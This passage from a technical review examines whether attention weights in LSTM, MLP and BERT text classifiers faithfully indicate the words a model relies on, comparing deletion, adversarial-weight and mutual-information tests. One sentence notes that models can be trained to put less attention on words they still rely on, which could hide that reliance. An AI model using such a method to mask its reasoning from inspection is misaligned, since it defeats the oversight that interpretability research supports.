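where σ contains the TextRank scores, scaled to add up to 1, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

The table shows the percentage of tokens removed before the prediction flips, first without the penalty and then with it, for BERT and two closely related models.

| Dataset | Random order, ordinary model | By attention weight | By Integrated Gradients |
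|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 66 | 55 → 42 | 63 → 61 |
| AG News | 67 | 43 → 53 | 63 → 57 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 51 | 25 → 14 | 42 → 33 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 44 | 40 → 19 | 42 → 33 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 54 | 43 → 39 | 50 → 45 |

Attention improved as an explanation on four of the five datasets and got worse on AG News, where the other methods improved. On SST and MultiRC, it improved much more than Integrated Gradients did, so a general increase in brittleness is unlikely to explain those gains. On the medical trials and the tweets, the two methods improved by similar amounts, so brittleness could explain most of the gain.

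A second test supports the result on SST. The researchers kept only the 20% of words with the most attention and trained a new classifier on them. Its F1 was 0.83 with words from the ordinary model and 0.87 with words from the penalised one. When they replaced the TextRank scores with equal scores for every word, F1 was 0.82, so the gain depended on the keywords, not just the penalty.

Chrysostomou and Aletras hoped to reduce the effects of mixing, but they did not measure it. The penalty controls where the classification token attends in the last layer, but not what information the earlier layers have put at those positions. It may succeed because keyword positions are good places to store evidence, rather than because mixing has stopped.

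A newer approach cuts the connections through which words mix. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took language models that others had already trained and gave each attention link a gate:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij · softmax_ij · v_j, where A_ij is 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and 0 otherwise.

Here q_i, k_j and v_j are the usual query, key and value vectors, and σ is the logistic function. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while requiring the model to predict text about as well as before. The pressure to close gates increases automatically whenever the model predicts better than its target.

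GPT-2 ended with 0.22% of its attention links, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Most of the attention links in these models are therefore unnecessary for predicting text. Explaining 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on a task took up to four times fewer attention heads and up to a hundred times fewer links between components.

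In earlier work, Meister and colleagues instead made the final attention weights sparse. On IMDB, sparser weights agreed less with measures of word importance. They suspect that the encoder responded by spreading information among more hidden states, which closing the gates inside the encoder prevents. Draye and colleagues tested circuits, the sets of components behind a behaviour, and not heatmaps of words, so it is not known whether their models also have more faithful heatmaps. Retraining may not always be worthwhile, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved a question-answering model's answers without it, by using their attention-based AT2 scores to prune the model's context.

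### Why does masked-word training not help BERT?

BERT had the worst results of the five encoders in the word-deletion tests, even though it is pretrained on masked-word prediction, the same task that made attention over an LSTM matter more. No experiment directly explains this, so what follows is conjecture.

The simplest possibility is that the LSTM result is weaker than it looks. With dot-product attention, masked-word training was meant to increase the F1 lost to shuffling, but it reduced the loss from 6.5 to 5.4 points on SST and from 22.9 to 18.5 on IMDB. Tutek's thesis also reports that masked-word training had an inconsistent effect on mutual information that varied a lot between runs, while tying worked reliably. The two findings also come from different tests, one that shuffles attention weights and one that deletes words, so BERT might do well on the first and an LSTM with masked-word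 training might do badly on the second.

The timing of the training tasks could also matter. Tutek and Šnajder trained the LSTM on both tasks at once, so it had to keep track of its words while learning to classify. Adapting BERT usually drops the masked-word task, so nothing prevents the states from drifting away from their words.

The task also trains the encoder to mix information between positions, because predicting a hidden word requires information from its neighbours, and to keep each visible word's information in place, because it has to predict those words too. A single-layer LSTM with 150 entries per state may have to compromise between the two. BERT-base has more layers and much larger states, so it can keep each word recoverable and still copy the rest of the text into every position, which would fit Brunner and colleagues' results.

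BERT's pretraining on predicting masked words may make its predictions less sensitive to deleted words. If BERT can infer a deleted "terrible" from the rest of an angry review, its prediction will flip only after many words are deleted, whichever ranking sets the order of deletion.

Some of these ideas would take little work to test. Researchers could keep training BERT on the masked-word task while they adapt it, then shuffle the weights of a pooling layer on top and delete words from both versions.

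### Dropping context altogether

The surest way to prevent an encoder from mixing information between words is to use one that processes each word separately, such as an MLP. Mohankumar and colleagues included an MLP in their accuracy comparison, which shows how much accuracy is lost by doing this.

| Dataset | LSTM | Diversity LSTM | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| IMDB | 89.5% | 88.5% | 88.3% |
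| Amazon | 93.7% | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| SNLI | 78.2% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| CNN news questions | 63.1% | 58.2% | 37.4% |
| bAbI, one fact | 99.1% | 100.0% | 42.0% |

On the two sets of film reviews, the Diversity LSTM has essentially no advantage over the MLP, so someone who wants a trustworthy heatmap for that kind of task might as well use the simpler model. On Amazon reviews the MLP scores almost six points lower, and on question answering it fails.

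A word-by-word encoder cannot avoid failing on bAbI. Suppose the story is "Sandra went to the garden. Daniel went to the kitchen." and the question is "Where is Sandra?" Swapping the two names leaves the same words in the story, so the encoder produces the same set of hidden states. The attention weights and their weighted sum are also the same, so the model must give the same answer to both stories, and at least one of those answers is wrong.

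The Diversity LSTM answers all of these questions correctly, so it must still combine each person with a place. Its conicity of 0.07 therefore allows a good deal of mixing, and a heatmap that shades only "garden" leaves out the name that made "garden" the right answer. It is unclear how well tying or Task-Scaling would work on such a task, because both sets of experiments covered only the classification of single texts, where a model can often do without context.

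## Evidence that attention over LSTM states is informative

Some experiments suggest that ordinary attention over an LSTM is a better guide to the words than the remedies in the previous section assume. Attention weights from a trained LSTM can help a simpler model that processes each word separately. Attention may also follow informative hidden states more closely over an LSTM than over a CNN or an MLP. Much of this work began as a reply to Jain and Wallace, who had searched for alternative attention weights that leave a prediction unchanged.

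### Different weights, same prediction

For each text, Jain and Wallace keep the hidden states fixed and look for k new sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that

maximise Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + (1/(k(k − 1))) Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾),

while changing the output by no more than ε. The first term pushes the new weights away from the original ones, and the second pushes them away from each other. The limit ε is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice the search replaces the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it.

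JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q.

It is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69, its maximum, when no word gets weight in both.

With an LSTM, the search came close to that maximum for a large number of texts. Distant alternatives were only slightly harder to find when one word had a large original weight. In the review that contains "what a waste of time", attention could move from "waste" to words like "was" while the output stayed at 0.01. The main exception was again the diabetes task, where attention could change much less on the summaries of diabetic patients. Jain and Wallace write that the "average" encoder behaves better on these tests, but they give no figures for it on this test.

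With any encoder, different attention weights can give a two-class model the same score. For a 179-word review, the weights can change in 177 independent ways without changing the score. Mixing affects how far the weights on the important words can move. In the earlier example, "The terrible film", the weight on "terrible" is 0.5. To keep the probability within 0.01 of its original value, that weight must stay between 0.48 and 0.52 without mixing, but can range from 0.35 to 0.66 with even mixing.

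The model's confidence matters here, as it did for shuffling. In the running-total version of the example, the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.998, and the weight on "terrible" can be anything from 0.09 to 1.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the search for alternative attention weights treats the weights as independent of the model, although the model computes them with a component trained jointly with its other parts. The search is also run separately for each text, so it never produces a model that would assign the alternative weights itself. They propose four other tests and run them on LSTMs with additive attention.

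The first test trains the model with equal attention weights instead of learned ones. The third uses the LSTM's attention weights in an MLP, and the fourth trains an adversary, a second LSTM with similar predictions but different attention weights. The table lists the F1 scores from these three tests.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
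| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| MLP, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| MLP, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| MLP, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Compared with equal weights, learned attention improved the LSTM by seven points on the diabetes task but by only one on SST. On the two news datasets, which the table leaves out, the gain was under one point. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets from their later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Finding alternative weights for such a model is unsurprising, since the training task did little to favor any particular ones.

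They then trained eight LSTMs that differed only in their random seeds and measured how far the resulting attention weights were from the original model's. On SST, the weights changed surprisingly little. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much between models that Jain and Wallace's distant alternatives look less remarkable. This test measures how stable attention weights are across retraining. It can't establish faithfulness, because two models with different attention weights may actually be using different words.

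Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the attention weights that a trained LSTM gave each text, then trained an MLP to classify the texts using those weights instead of learning its own. On all four datasets, the MLP did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it had learned itself, and it also beat an LSTM with equal attention weights. On IMDB, the MLP with the LSTM's weights matched the full LSTM.

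The MLP's success with the LSTM's attention weights is the best evidence that weights computed from mixed states still carry useful information about the words at the same positions. The MLP's hidden state at a position depends only on the word there, so a large weight on an uninformative word does not help it. If the LSTM had moved the evidence from "terrible" to its state at "film", and attention had followed, the MLP would have received a large weight on "film" and lost most of the evidence.

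The gain is 5.4 points on the diabetes task and 1.7 on IMDB, but only 1.1 on anemia and 0.7 on SST. The paper gives no margin of error for these scores.

A more basic problem is that the weights come from a model that has read the whole text. This can be a legitimate advantage, since an LSTM can give "good" less weight after "not". But the weights could also encode the LSTM's prediction. For example, an LSTM might attend to a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. An MLP with these weights would learn that full stops mean "positive" and would classify as well as the LSTM, even though the weights highlight only punctuation. Nothing in the results suggests this extreme case occurred, but some of the gain could have arisen in a similar way. The test measures how useful the weights are to another model, not whether the LSTM relied on the words they highlight.

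**A trained adversary.** The last test repeats the search for alternative weights, but with a complete model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new LSTM to minimise

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a‖α_b),

where a is the adversary, b is the original model and TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. A larger λ puts more pressure on the adversary to attend elsewhere. One set of parameters now has to work for every text, so this is much harder than adjusting the weights for each text separately.

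The adversaries still had considerable success. On IMDB, an adversary with an average JSD of 0.41 had an F1 of 0.906, and one with a JSD of 0.62 had 0.905. Pushing the JSD to its maximum reduced F1 to 0.888. On SST, the weights could change almost without limit with hardly any loss in performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate. But they confirm that alternative weights exist, and say this should make anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation cautious.

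The bottom row of the table suggests what these adversaries were doing. On SST and IMDB, the weights of an adversary with a JSD of about 0.62 made the MLP much worse than equal weights did. They therefore fell mostly on words that are little use by themselves. Yet the adversarial LSTMs that produced them had F1 scores of 0.815 and 0.905, about the same as the original models. The most likely explanation is that their encoders had carried evidence to the attended positions. So an LSTM trained in the normal way tends to attend to informative words, but it could classify just as well without doing so. (On the anemia task the adversary's weights worked well in the MLP, partly because they stayed closer to the original ones.)

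Madsen and colleagues criticise this kind of test because changing the training objective produces a different model from the one whose attention is in question. Adversarial training shows what the architecture can do, but an ordinarily trained LSTM may behave differently. Bastings and Filippova describe a related experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put less attention on chosen words while demonstrably still relying on them. Someone could use this method to hide a model's reliance on certain words, even if ordinary training rarely has this effect.

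Wiegreffe and Pinter did not claim to show that attention is faithful. Their plain-language account, AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), cautions against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourages researchers to run tests on their own tasks.

### The adversary with both encoders

Because Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries only for LSTMs, their results leave open whether attention over an MLP is any harder to manipulate. Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, trained adversaries for both encoders, with nine random seeds each. They scaled the two distances to run from 0 to 1 and gave them equal importance in the loss, which removes the need to choose λ. Their score for each model is

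(scaled TVD between predictions) / (scaled JSD between weights), with a maximum of 1.

A score near 0 means that the adversary found very different weights with almost the same predictions.

| Dataset | LSTM | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Anemia | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| SST | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| IMDB | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| AG News | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Artificial texts, one informative word | 0.03 | 0.82 |
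| Artificial texts, 75% informative words | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

The MLP scores higher on every real dataset. On IMDB, both adversaries moved their attention almost as far as possible from the original. The LSTM adversary still had an F1 of 0.89, while the MLP adversary's fell to 0.16.

The artificial texts each contain 50 to 100 words, of which one expresses a sentiment and the rest are all "something". On these texts, the LSTM adversary reached an F1 of 0.95 with weights that had practically no positions in common with the original model's. Since only one position in each text contains the sentiment word, at least one of the two models must attend only to filler, yet both classify nearly all the texts correctly. This is possible only if the encoder moves or copies the evidence to other positions.

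The last row shows a weakness in the score. As with shuffling, when a text repeats its evidence, even an MLP's attention can change without changing the prediction, so the score falls almost to zero. The score measures whether the heatmap is the only one possible, which depends on redundancy in the text as well as on the encoder. Comparing the two columns is more informative than looking at either alone, since both encoders process the same texts.

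### Does attention find the informative hidden state?

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) tests the attention layer separately from the encoder to find out whether the states with the largest weights contain the most information about the model's output. Its standard is mutual information, which does not depend on gradients or deletions.

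1. Rank the positions in each test text by attention weight.
2. Put the top-ranked hidden states from all the texts in one group, the second-ranked states in another, and so on.
3. Sort the states into between 50 and 200 clusters and the outputs of a two-class model into five, then calculate the mutual information between the clusters for each group.
4. Compare the groups' mutual information with their average attention, using a version of Kendall's τ that penalises mistakes near the top of the ranking more heavily.

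They did this for three encoders, three scoring functions and eleven of Jain and Wallace's datasets, with ten runs of each combination. The third scoring function, "deep" attention, passes each state through several layers before scoring it. The table shows the average τ. The MLP figures are not in the paper but can be calculated from the averages.

| Encoder | Additive attention | Deep attention |
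|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| CNN | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| MLP | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Average of the three | 0.80 | 0.74 |

With additive attention, this order is the reverse of that in most of the earlier tests, where the LSTM ranked behind the CNN and the MLP.

The results are compatible because the earlier tests were about words. If attention gave a high weight to the state at "film" because that state carried the evidence from "terrible", as in the earlier example, Wen and colleagues would count this as a success, although the heatmap would shade the wrong word. They acknowledge this limit, writing that a full explanation would also have to connect the model's output to its input words.

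When Wen and colleagues reran Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, τ was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower for the adversarial LSTMs than for the ordinary ones on the seven classification datasets. On AG News, the adversary's weights were almost as far from the original as they could be, with a JSD of 0.66, yet τ fell by just 0.05. Wen and colleagues regard this as a sign that attention is robust. But the MLP test showed that an adversary's weights can be very bad guides to words. Together, these results imply that attention over an LSTM can track the informative states while its heatmap highlights the wrong words. The comparison is slightly inexact because the adversaries in the MLP test were pushed somewhat harder to differ from the original weights.

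Wen and colleagues also tested which component was responsible. When they froze a trained LSTM's hidden states and trained a new attention layer on them, τ stayed the same or rose slightly on every dataset, so the attention layer can evidently learn to find informative states that already exist. When they instead froze the attention scores and trained a new encoder, τ fell on every dataset, by between 0.07 on SNLI and 1.70 on the one-fact bAbI questions. This suggests that the encoder does not simply move information to the states that receive the most attention. However, the paper describes the frozen values as constant, and if they were all equal, the encoder had no ranking to follow.

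Two features of the method weaken the 0.92 as evidence about heatmaps. Each group pools states from the whole dataset, so τ can be high even when the rankings are poor in many individual texts. The averages also include question answering and natural language inference, where τ fell for all three encoders and fell most for the MLP. A word-by-word encoder can't solve the bAbI questions, so part of its low average comes from tasks it is unsuited to.

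### The scoring function matters too

In this experiment, τ differed at least as much between scoring functions as between encoders. Averaged over the three encoders, τ was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention. With additive attention, τ for the LSTM was about 0.3 higher than for the MLP and only 0.04 higher than for the CNN.

Additive attention also did better in Chrysostomou and Aletras's word-deletion tests, described earlier, by about the same margin as the MLP over BERT. But Jain and Wallace describe their results for the two functions as generally comparable, so the difference does not appear in every test.

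Flat attention weights may partly explain low τ values. Wen and colleagues noticed that models with a low τ tended to spread their attention more evenly, and when two weights are almost equal, their order means little. To test this, they replaced the softmax with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and, at the setting they chose, tends to produce more uneven weights. τ rose or was unchanged in 85 of 99 models, including 31 of the 33 with additive attention. The weights in Tutek and Šnajder's early dot-product models all converged to the same value, an extreme form of the problem.

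Small differences in shading on a heatmap therefore deserve little trust, and a gap between encoders measured with one scoring function may not hold for another.

### When the task requires attention

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from classifying single texts, where attention often contributes little. Vashishth and colleagues argue that this explains the disagreement, and that attention becomes interpretable when its weights depend on a second input. Translation is their clearest case. On a dataset of image captions, a recurrent model with learned attention had a BLEU score of 31.3. Training with equal weights reduced the score to 20.9, and replacing the learned weights with equal ones after training reduced it to 1.9. Classifiers of single texts lost at most a few points when trained with equal weights.

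They also found that shuffling the self-attention weights of transformers had a substantial effect, this time on single texts as well. They attribute this to self-attention comparing each position with the others, which makes each weight depend on more than one hidden state. Transformers mix information across words at least as thoroughly as LSTMs do, so contextualised states do not always make the weights unimportant to the output.

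The task may account for some of what looks like an effect of the encoder. Madsen and colleagues provide some support for this, since they used the same LSTM design throughout and their results still covered most of the scale. In their retraining test, attention scored between 66.5% and 77.7% on the three sets of bAbI questions, far above its score on SST. Its high score on diabetes fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that learned weights helped most there. Its very low score on anemia does not fit their results, because learned weights helped more there than on the film reviews.

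But if the task explained the gap between encoders, the gap should disappear when both encoders are used for a task that requires attention. We can test this with Jain and Wallace's correlations between attention and gradients.

| Dataset | LSTM | "Average" encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (average of three classes) | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| CNN news questions | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.66 |
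| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The gap is smaller on SNLI than on film reviews, where it was a little under 0.3, but larger on the bAbI questions. Although the news and bAbI questions need attention, the LSTM's attention weights agree less with its gradients on them than on film reviews. These figures have the weaknesses discussed earlier, including the agreement that the "average" encoder gets automatically and its poor accuracy on question answering. They still make it unlikely that the choice of single-text tasks produced the gap.

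A model can depend heavily on its attention weights even when those weights don't correspond to the right words. Attention is indispensable in translation, yet Bastings and Filippova cite work by Ding and colleagues in which gradient-based and similar methods aligned words better than attention did. The task seems to determine mainly how much the weights matter, while the encoder determines what information the weighted states contain.

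This literature still covers a limited range of tasks and models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the explanatory role of attention as contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly used encoder models for classification.

### States or words, this model or another

People read an attention heatmap as information about the words and about the model that made the prediction. Sorting the tests by whether they examine the words and whether they examine that model removes much of the apparent contradiction between their results.

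| Test | What the weights are supposed to identify | Which model the test describes |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative weights for each text (Jain and Wallace) | Hidden states | The original model |
| Mutual information with the output (Wen and colleagues) | Hidden states | The original model, averaged over many texts |
| Trained adversary (Wiegreffe and Pinter; Amini and Kosseim) | Hidden states | A new model with similar predictions |
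| LSTM weights in an MLP (Wiegreffe and Pinter) | Words | An MLP |
| Masking words and retraining (Madsen and colleagues) | Words | New models of the same design |
| Gradients and word deletion (earlier sections) | Words | The original model |

The results most favourable to the LSTM come from the mutual-information test, the MLP test and retraining. The first concerns hidden states rather than words, and the other two measure whether the highlighted words are useful to a different model. Only the tests in the last row concern both the words and the original model, and on these tests attention over an LSTM generally does worse than attention over an MLP.
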